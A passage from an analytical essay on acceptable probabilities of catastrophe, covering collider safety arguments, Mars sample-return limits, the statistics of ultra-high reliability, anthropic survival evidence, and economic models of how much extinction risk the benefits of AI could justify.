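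On these figures, Kent's limit looks far too strict, since nobody would close a useful laboratory to save 60 cents a year. But $600 trillion comes to only $100,000 for each of the six billion people then alive. If Kent's 10^17 future lives were worth $100,000 each, a risk of 10^-15 would cost $10 million a year. Under cost-benefit analysis, the disagreement over the limit therefore becomes mostly one about how many future people there will be and how much they count.

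### Would strict limits stop all research?

Another objection is that no one could meet limits like 10^-15, and that applying them consistently would halt many activities besides collider research. Kent thinks this objection is premature, because physicists could have lowered the bounds for RHIC with more theoretical work, and perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, before running the collider at full power. If they could not lower the bound far enough for some future experiment, he thinks they should postpone or abandon it.

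The objection is stronger for activities other than physics. Collider physicists can point to billions of years of natural collisions, but a biologist who modifies a virus, or a government that changes its nuclear strategy, has no similar record. No amount of preparation would bring their bounds on the risk near 10^-15. Kent replies that people should wait for specific examples before worrying that the policy is unworkable, and should reconsider it if it is. Such examples are not hard to find, so a limit this low may be usable only where similar events have already happened many times in nature.

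Other critics told Kent that people do not live to maximise their life expectancy, and that humanity should not either. Many people, for example, climb mountains. Kent concedes that survival is not the only value, but thinks public policy counts lives because people agree more about their importance than about anything else. He could also have replied that climbers choose their own risk.

### The asteroid test

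Physicists and officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a different standard, under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. If such an impact had between a 10% and a 100% chance of wiping out humanity, the yearly risk of extinction would be between 10^-9 and 10^-8. An experiment would then be acceptable if its risk were below about 10^-9 a year, or far below that under a more cautious version of the standard.

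The test has some appeal because humanity already lives with the risk from asteroids, and an experiment that adds much less risk would hardly change its prospects. But 10^-9 is a million times higher than Kent's limit, and allows six expected deaths a year in a population of six billion. RHIC would not quite have passed on the supernova evidence alone, because that evidence put the upper bound on its risk at twice the test's limit.

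Kent objects that an existing risk does not excuse adding another. Everyone alive today will probably die of natural causes within 120 years, but a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that so many others die anyway. He also points out that asteroid impacts may be avoidable, because people can look for asteroids and might be able to deflect them. If a good deflection programme cut the natural risk by 99%, a limit tied to that risk would require every experiment to become a hundred times safer.

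The test also leaves open which natural risk to use for comparison. Ord estimates the risk from all natural dangers together at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year. Using that figure would make the test a thousand times more lenient. Like other limits that apply to one activity at a time, the test also allows the total risk to grow as more activities are added.

Kent doesn't claim to have refuted the test. He says many thoughtful people find it reasonable and many others find it irrational, and that until they agree, nobody can use it to justify a risk to everyone.

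### A safety case with no number

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was designed for much higher energies than RHIC. Dar and his colleagues had already noticed that their supernova argument would be about 50,000 times weaker for the LHC's collisions between lead nuclei, and they advised finding better arguments. On the same assumptions, a bound of 2 in 100 million becomes about 1 in 1,000.

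CERN's managers commissioned a safety study, published in 2003, and an update before the Large Hadron Collider started. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) repeated the earlier conclusion that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". They did not set an acceptable probability of disaster. Four of the five authors worked at CERN.

Their main argument was again that equivalent collisions had already happened in nature. The two largest detectors would each record about 10^17 proton collisions. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed, which equals about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun has undergone the equivalent of a billion programmes, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10^31.

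These numbers are less conclusive than they seem, for the same reason as at RHIC. A tiny black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues first cited Stephen Hawking's theory, which predicts that such black holes would evaporate almost at once, though no experiment has directly detected the predicted radiation. They then argued that if the black holes did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would already have stopped billions of those made by cosmic rays without any visible effect.

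The remaining possibility is stable, neutral black holes, which would require further departures from known physics. In theories with seven or more dimensions of space-time, they would grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years. With only five or six, they would grow faster, but cosmic rays would also have produced them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which still exist even though they are dense enough to stop neutral black holes. Measurements from RHIC indicated that collisions at the LHC would be even less likely to make strangelets than those at RHIC.

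This is a much better safety case than RHIC's, because someone who rejects one step still has to answer the next. But it doesn't give a level of confidence for the argument as a whole. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) uses a population of 6.5 billion. With that many people, keeping expected deaths below one would require being sure enough to put the chance of disaster below about 1.5 in 10 billion, and the chance of a mistake in the argument may be larger than that.

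Using survival as evidence also has a general problem, because if a disaster had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* corrects for this and concludes that such natural catastrophes happen to a planet less than about once in a billion years. Since RHIC's collisions were at least a thousand times rarer than natural ones, the yearly risk from accelerators is below 10^-12. That bound is a thousand times lower than the asteroid test requires, but a thousand times higher than Kent's limit allows. It also depends on natural collisions being equivalent to artificial ones, which was the point in dispute.

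### Samples from Mars

Unlike the collider physicists, the organisers of missions to Mars have a numerical limit set before the event. Scientists want to bring Martian rock and soil to Earth, and there is a very small chance that this material contains living things that could spread here. In a 2012 report for the European Space Agency, a study group of the European Science Foundation recommended keeping the probability of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle, ten nanometres across or larger, below one in a million.

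Earlier requirements covered particles of about 200 nanometres. The group chose a smaller size because biologists had since learned more about very small microbes and about virus-like particles that carry genes between bacteria. It also called the release of any particle larger than 50 nanometres unacceptable under all circumstances, although no engineer can guarantee that none will be released.

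The one-in-a-million limit covers only a leak, so it is less lenient than it looks beside 10^-15. A leaked particle would cause a catastrophe only if it contained something alive or biologically active that survived on Earth, spread and did enormous harm. If each of these four steps had a 1-in-100 chance, given the ones before, the risk of catastrophe would be 10^-14. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the group based its limit instead on a judgement about how reliable the containment should be.

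Setting a limit on leaks of Martian material makes sense because engineers can test seals, crash-landing capsules and laboratory filters many times with none of it inside. At a collider, the feared event would itself start the catastrophe, so there is no earlier failure to measure.

A similar argument to the cosmic-ray one applies to samples brought back from Mars. Asteroid impacts have thrown rocks off Mars, and some have landed on Earth without any known harm. But most were exposed to radiation in space for a very long time, while a spacecraft would deliver its samples quickly and protect them on the way. As with strangelets, the natural evidence is reassuring only if these differences don't affect the risk.

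The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harming the Earth's environment with material from space, but doesn't specify an acceptable probability of harm. No mission has yet applied the one-in-a-million limit. In January 2026 the US Congress declined to fund NASA's existing plan for bringing back the samples its rover has gathered on Mars. China plans to launch its own sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, in about 2028.

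## How can a limit be shown to be met when there can be no trial run?

Engineers can test a capsule designed to bring back Martian rock before it carries any, but the only direct test of whether a collider destroys the Earth is to run it. Anyone who sets a limit on that risk therefore needs another way to show that the collider meets it. Setting a limit does not ensure that it is met. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from an institute that warns of extinction from AI, gives NASA's limit on the risk of killing the crew on a space mission as 1 in 270, while the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100.

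### What the number means

People use "probability" in at least three senses. A frequency is the share of trials in which something happens over a long series, which is useful to an insurer but not for an event that can happen only once. A propensity is a physical tendency of a particular set-up, such as the tendency of a radium atom to decay within a year. That makes sense for a single trial, but the laws of nature determine whether a bomb can ignite the atmosphere, so the propensity of the first atomic test to do so was presumably either 0 or close to 1. If Compton did say three in a million, he must have meant a degree of belief, which is how confident someone should be given their evidence.

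Degrees of belief can still draw on frequencies if the new event belongs to a class of similar ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the known events may be a misleading sample of the class, or the new event may not belong to it.

For someone who starts out knowing nothing about the chance of failure, the chance that the next trial fails after n successes in n trials is 1/(n + 2). For a new collider, someone could count a million earlier physics experiments, none of which destroyed the Earth, and get about one in a million. Counting only thirty earlier colliders gives 1 in 32, and counting only machines of the same energy, of which there are none, gives 1 in 2. Nobody should believe the last figure, because physicists do know something about collisions, but their confidence then comes from theory rather than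 from counting past trials.

Such judgements are common in engineering. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials either, and argues that people who have to choose must use rough expert judgements. That is a fair defence of using degrees of belief, but it doesn't help much with a limit of one in a billion, since few experts can tell that apart from one in a million by judgement alone.

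### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose n independent trials produce no failures. The largest failure probability p that would still give at least a 5% chance of this result satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a complication that has not occurred in a hundred operations could still have a true rate of about 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report that an operation has never gone wrong.

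A manufacturer would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to fly that many hours.

Like the collider bounds, this is only an upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in further calculations in order to be cautious may backfire, and recommends including everything else people know. However, that knowledge then has to do most of the work. Littlewood and Strigini show that for an observer who starts with no relevant beliefs, the chance that a system will run for another t hours after t0 hours without failure is:

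t0/(t0 + t)

After 1,000 safe hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. In one example, an observer can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the system will probably last a million only if they believed roughly that before the test began.

More testing doesn't always help. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers test runs that may depend on one another, so that one success makes the next more likely whatever the software's quality. If an assessor makes the most cautious assumptions consistent with what they know, a very long series of successes can eventually reduce their confidence that the software is good enough.

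### Shortcuts that lead back to the same problem

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines ways to avoid the long tests needed to measure very low failure rates. The target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. If testers ran 10,000 copies of a system that just met this target at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

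One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment Littlewood and Strigini cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed the first bug, and on less than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, and the rest are harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

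The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version is wrong on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will be wrong on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to make mistakes in the same places.

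Testers also can't confirm independence at the level they need. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, so the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. They would then expect a joint failure only about once in ten billion hours and underestimate the risk by a factor of about a thousand.

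Simulation works better for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Littlewood and Strigini, returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but say the main doubt is then whether the simulator is right. If a simulation of the first atomic bomb test contained a mistake about nitrogen, all of a billion runs would contain the same mistake.

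### What regulators do instead

Aviation relies on prescribed development methods for software. Littlewood and Strigini summarised this approach as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove the software achieves it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some people called this a caricature, but a standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of how software was developed, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

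Reliability requirements have meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor had to fail no more than once in ten million demands, while the requirement for a later British reactor design was once in a billion. In 2011 there was still no agreement on how much reliability anyone could claim for a system on the grounds that its builders had followed the recommended practices.

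Some engineers conclude that regulators should give up on quantifying software reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can measure it in at least some cases, and that in those cases engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that when the evidence falls short, it is more honest for regulators to refuse the system or to openly set a looser limit, which makes the decision a political one about acceptable risk.

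They also point out that good development practice is mainly evidence that software has no faults at all, and is little help in estimating how often faulty software would fail. Physicists make the same kind of claim when they call a disaster impossible, so the risk depends on how likely they are to be mistaken.

### When the argument may be wrong

In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg turn this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The total risk is:

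P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose this risk is one in a billion, the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The first term, for a sound argument, is then about one in a billion, and the second, for a flawed one, is one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. In the table, the report's figure varies while the two assumptions about flaws stay the same.

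| Risk according to the report | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| Impossible | 1 in a million |

The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, but once the calculated risk is below about one in a million, lowering it further makes almost no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability of disaster below 10^-40. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

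A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. One statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. The supernova argument for the safety of RHIC had about thirty steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

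Physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy, but it released 15. Their estimate was too low because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

Such error rates make it hard to show that a very strict limit, such as Kent's 10^-15, has been met. If a safety argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw has to be below 10^-12, and the argument itself can't show that. Physicists could add more arguments. If each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 when all of them fail, it takes four arguments to bring the second term down to 10^-15. But independent arguments are hard to find, because physicists share theories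 and training and, like the programmers, may go wrong in the same difficult places.

Ord and his colleagues answer several objections. Uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Even if there is a 90% chance that their own argument is wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million. The formula also doesn't imply that people shouldn't drop a pencil, because without a plausible way for a falling pencil to end the world, refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so.

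The weakest part of the calculation is the risk given a flaw. An argument can contain a mistake and still reach the right conclusion, as proofs in mathematics often do. Physicists corrected the arguments about RHIC more than once, and each time they still concluded that it was safe. If the risk given a flaw were one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, flaws would add only one in a trillion to the total. Ord and his colleagues reply that nobody should assume such a low value without a substantive argument. That seems right, but their 1 in 1,000 is also only an illustration. The formula shows that people can't rely on 10^-40, but not that the true figure is anywhere near one in a million.

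### Evidence from having survived

Humanity's survival record may not be a sound substitute for trial runs, because nobody would be here to observe the record if humanity had gone extinct. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If each year is counted as a trial, the rule of three limits the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes to about 1 in 67,000. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* uses the record in a similar way.

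*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the past looks safer than it was because only survivors can examine it. In its example, a planet has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption and 50 have one that their inhabitants survive, so only 1 in 11 of the planets with survivors has an eruption in its past. The true chance is 5.5 times what the survivors' records suggest. If no one could survive an eruption, survivors' records would show none, however common eruptions were. The paper concludes that historical records are not a reliable guide to the probability of events certain to cause extinction.

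Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half the evidence, because long survival is a sign that eruptions are rare. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet find two eruptions in 22 periods and wonder whether the chance per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Given that they survived, a record of only two eruptions is about 15 times more likely if the chance is 1 in 2. But surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times more likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 5,000 to one, the same ratio they would get from seeing two heads in 22 tosses of a biased coin.

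Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance and would have seen its destruction if it had happened. The Martian and the human know the same facts about eruptions, so they should reach the same conclusion, even though only the Martian could have found a different record. Survivorship bias works differently. A researcher who picks ten 100-year-olds and finds that none has died of a heart attack learns nothing about their diet, but one who picks ten young people at random and sees all of them reach 100 learns a lot.

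Thomas's reply seems convincing for hazards that keep a steady rate, though he expects disagreement with one of its assumptions, about how people should reason when their own existence depends on chance. Even if he is right, a record of two hundred thousand years is too short to show that a limit of one in a billion a year is met, and it provides little evidence about a technology invented last year.

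### Learning by trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that demanding proof of safety in advance was itself dangerous. In *Searching for Safety*, he argued that people become safer by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. If they must know how an action will turn out before they take it, they can't act at all. Existing hazards then keep causing harm that new methods might have prevented, and people who have dealt with few difficulties are poorly prepared for the next one. In an earlier book, he and the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people may be less used to it.

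Aviation supports his view, since manufacturers learned much of what they know from crashes. But his method requires people to survive their mistakes, and nobody can learn from an irreversible error that kills everyone. His warning about the harm inaction can do still applies to such gambles, but they can't be made safer by learning from mistakes, as he proposes.

People also have to notice a mistake before they can learn from it. A flat spare tyre, an example from the MIRI essay, may go unnoticed until someone needs it, and so may an aircraft's broken backup pump. A long period without trouble may therefore mean only that nobody has yet needed the broken safeguard.

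Experience with small harms can make people less careful about large ones. *Cognitive biases*, a paper on how people judge risk, gives the example of a dam that stops regular minor floods. People build on the flood plain, and when a large flood comes, it does so much damage that average yearly losses rise.

### Rehearsals short of the real event

People who can't risk an irreversible error can still look for smaller errors. They commonly rely on four kinds of partial evidence, each of which falls short in a different way.

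Component data work well when the parts fail independently, because engineers can then safely measure each part's failure rate and multiply the rates, as with the two aircraft pumps. But the accuracy of the result also depends on the model of how the parts fit together. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers usually take this model from the design, so a mistake in the design appears in the model too.

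Relying on a small-scale test means assuming that the full-scale event will behave like a larger version of it. Bridge builders can often assume this because they know what puts a bridge under stress and can build in a margin. But software can work on a million inputs and fail on the next for no visible reason. Physical thresholds cause a similar problem. If a reaction can sustain itself only above a certain temperature, a hundred safe tests below that temperature do not show what happens above it.

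Near misses are closer to the real event, and they are much more common than disasters. If a plant has ten near misses a year, and about one in 1,000 would lead to an explosion, an explosion should happen about once a century. Engineers usually estimate that fraction from past explosions, which show which kinds of near miss were serious. An unprecedented disaster has no past cases to learn from. Poor records also make the risk harder to estimate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) shows that when assessors of self-driving cars can't tell which kinds of failure occurred, they have to assume the least favourable combination to be sure they don't overstate their confidence.

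Staged exposure means starting with a few people, a small area or low power, and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. Kent suggested cautious preliminary experiments of this kind for RHIC. The method protects people if the harm appears quickly and stays within the stage that caused it. Releasing a modified insect on one island fails the second condition if the insect can cross the sea, because the first stage then exposes the whole world.

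## How large a risk could the benefits justify, and what is waiting worth?

Staged tests can reveal some dangers, but they rarely reduce a risk to zero, so people must decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The limits proposed for chemical plants and colliders depend little on the benefits. Economists who weigh risks directly against benefits have found that a large enough benefit could justify an extinction risk of several per cent, and sometimes far more.

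### The break-even risk

Let U₀ be the value of the future if people refuse a gamble, and U₁ its value if they take the gamble and win. Extinction counts as zero. If the chance of extinction is p, the gamble is worth (1 − p) × U₁, which is more than U₀ as long as p is below:

p* = 1 − U₀/U₁

Winning would have to double the value of the future to justify a 50% risk. A gain of 1% justifies a risk of about 1%.

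To use the formula, people have to compare the value of being alive with the value of being richer. American policymakers value preventing a death at about $10 million. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, divides this by the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, which makes each year worth $250,000, about six times the $40,000 an average American consumes in a year. Someone with these values would accept a 1% risk of death for a permanent 6% rise in consumption.

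For larger gains, the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, the logarithmic utility curve 6 + ln c and the curve 7 − 1/c both fit the figure of six. They give similar values for small gains but different values for large ones.

| Rise in consumption | Break-even risk, 6 + ln c | Break-even risk, 7 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | About 1% | About 1% |
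| Twofold | 10% | 8% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14.2% |
| Unlimited | Any risk below 100% | 14.3% |

On the logarithmic curve, every tenfold rise in consumption adds the same 2.3 units, so a large enough rise can justify any risk short of certain extinction. On the other curve, which levels off, a year of life can never be worth more than 7 units. Life today already has six-sevenths of that value, so even unlimited consumption can't justify a risk above 1/7. Jones finds the logarithmic result unappealing, and many economists prefer curves that level off.

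### Running a dangerous technology for a while

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for every year that people use it, but each year of use also carries a fixed risk of extinction. People should continue as long as:

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

The value of a year of life is again expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, the left side starts at 6%, which is less than 10%, so people should start using the AI. As they grow richer, each year of life becomes worth more relative to extra consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten times their yearly consumption. On the logarithmic curve, they reach that point after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33%. On the curve 7 − 1/c, they reach it after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen 57% and the total risk has reached 4%.

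At a yearly risk of 2%, the left side starts at 12%, so the best choice on either curve is never to use the AI. Doubling the yearly risk from 1% changes the best choice on the logarithmic curve from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none. Jones says both yearly risks are made up, and nobody can measure the real one well enough to distinguish 1% from 2%.

His second model is closer to a one-shot gamble, because people run the whole risk when they adopt the AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes unlimited immediately. In some versions AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. The third curve levels off even faster than 7 − 1/c.

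| What AI brings | Nearly logarithmic | 7 − 1/c | Third curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, longer lives | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption, longer lives | 95% | 30% | 27% |

People who refuse the AI still get 2% growth every year, so they have less to gain from it. On the curve 7 − 1/c, unlimited consumption therefore justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half the earlier 14.3%.

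On the curves that level off, longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than wealth does. In this model a second century of life is worth as much as the first, apart from a discount for being later, whereas a second car adds less to someone's life than the first. Giving the future more weight can then move the acceptable risk either way. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without longer lives, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. With longer lives it rises from 30% to 91%, because the extra years count for more too.

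Part of that rise comes from population growth, since fewer people die while the birth rate stays the same. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. Both results depend on the assumption that people who refuse the AI will never find another way to live to 200.

### Paying to reduce the risk

A gamble can pass the break-even test and still be a bad choice if people could make it safer for less than the safety is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over the next twenty years, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

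For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the scenarios he models for AI, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations is ignored. The best level can be much higher if their welfare is included. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's commentary on the paper, quotes 29.5% of GDP a year.

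### Whose lives count?

Jones points out that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument for this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might live on for a billion years. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater.

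Counting only people alive today, Parfit's second war is only slightly worse than his first. Of 8.2 billion people, the first would kill about 8.1 billion, and the second would also kill the remaining 82 million. Almost all of the difference he saw comes from the people who would never be born.

Even so, counting future people doesn't always lower the break-even risk. Suppose there will be n generations, and that life for each is worth 6 without a technology and 7 with it. If refusing the gamble means that no generation ever gets the technology, the number of generations cancels out:

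(1 − p) × 7n = 6n, so p* = 1/7

But suppose later generations would get the technology safely if the present one refused. The gamble then benefits only one generation but still endangers all of them:

(1 − p) × 7n = 6 + 7(n − 1), so p* = 1/(7n)

The break-even risk is 1 in 7,000 with a thousand generations. It falls to 1 in 70 million with ten million generations, which is roughly the ratio of future to present lives in Kent's collider calculation.

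In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar reasoning to argue that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological progress by more than ten million years. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would use up 1% of its future, the same expected loss as a 1% chance of losing everything. If everyone who might ever live counts equally, it doesn't matter that nobody now alive would benefit from such a delay.

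People with a person-affecting view reject this. They hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and someone who never exists doesn't miss anything. This fits how most people think about having children. A couple who decide not to have any haven't harmed the child they might have had. Under this view, the main harm of extinction is to the people it kills.

The view also has consequences that are hard to accept. Policies affect who meets whom and which children are born, so a government that ruined the climate over two centuries might harm nobody, because the people living in the ruined world would not otherwise have existed. Extinction would also be no loss under this view if everyone alive grew old happily and had no children. Many people care about humanity's future for its own sake and would consider that ending a loss even if it harmed no future person.

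Someone who does count future people may still doubt how much they add to the sum. If Ord's one-in-six risk per century continued, humanity could expect to last only about six centuries, counting the one in which it died out. Counting each century as one generation brings the break-even risk back up to 1 in 42. Much of the future might also be miserable, as in Pettigrew's argument. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that democratic governments can't use the argument from future generations to guide policy, because following it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

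### Gamble now or later

The generations example shows that the acceptable risk depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. People rarely have to choose between gambling now and never gambling. They can usually refuse today and change their minds next year, but they can't reverse a gamble they have lost.

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this asymmetry to decisions such as whether to develop a wild valley. A government that preserves the valley can still build there later, but one that floods it can't restore it if people turn out to value it more than expected. If more information is coming, keeping the choice open has value in itself, called option value, and the government should count it against building now. The French economist Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year.

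Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of killing everyone as soon as people use it. There are two periods, and life in each is worth 6 without the technology and 7 with it. Waiting one period reveals whether the technology is safe.

- Never using it is worth 6 + 6 = 12.
- Using it now is worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6.
- Waiting, and then using it only if it is safe, is worth 6 + 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 = 12.9.

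Gambling is better than never gambling, because the 10% risk is below 1/7. Waiting is better still. It delays a benefit that people would probably have enjoyed, an expected loss of 0.9, but removes a 10% chance of losing two periods worth 6 each, an expected gain of 1.2.

Waiting is worth more when the future is longer. With n periods, gambling immediately is best only if the risk is below 1/(6n + 1). For two periods, the threshold is 1 in 13. For someone with 40 years left who could learn the answer in one year, it is 1 in 241, or about 0.4%. The same person would accept a 14% risk if the choice were now or never.

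The two-period example generously assumes a perfect test. If the test caught only half of fatal technologies, waiting would be worth 12.6, the same as gambling now. If it revealed nothing, waiting and then gambling would be worth only 12.3. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if people learn enough from it or use the time to make the technology safer.

Some dangers also stay hidden until people use the technology more widely. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator overseeing a company that learns both by waiting and by scaling up, can't undo scaling up, and may care less than society about harms. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee, however the company learns, by capping how far the company may expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. Expanding more slowly than the cap allows causes no problem, because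 it keeps more options open.

### What waiting costs

The two-period example assumes that nothing bad happens during the wait and that nobody else takes the gamble. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI that matches human abilities, points out that if ruin is equally likely no matter who moves first, delaying gives no protection. Whoever waits bears the same risk and may also lose the prize.

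A careless rival can make waiting worse than gambling. In the example, suppose a rival's use of the technology would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and the rival would share the benefits if it worked. If the rival acts during the first period, the future is worth 0.8 × 14 = 11.2. Waiting is then better only if the chance that the rival acts in that period is below about 18%. This argument is dangerous if everyone accepts it, because two developers who would both prefer to wait may each rush for fear of the other.

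Other catastrophes can also happen while people wait. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of introducing superintelligent AI against background risks that it might remove. Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, and safety research cuts the AI risk by a tenth every year. If only survival matters, people should wait as long as another year's research would lower the AI risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points, which means waiting until the AI risk is just under 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

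They would accept more risk because they are going to die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. If a technology could prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would lose as many present lives, on average, as a 0.76% risk of extinction.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this argument for people now alive, setting aside the future generations that dominated his 2003 paper. He compares creating superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. People have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. The break-even risk, at which creating superintelligence would leave life expectancy unchanged, is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI added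 only 20 years to the original 40, the break-even risk would still be 33%.

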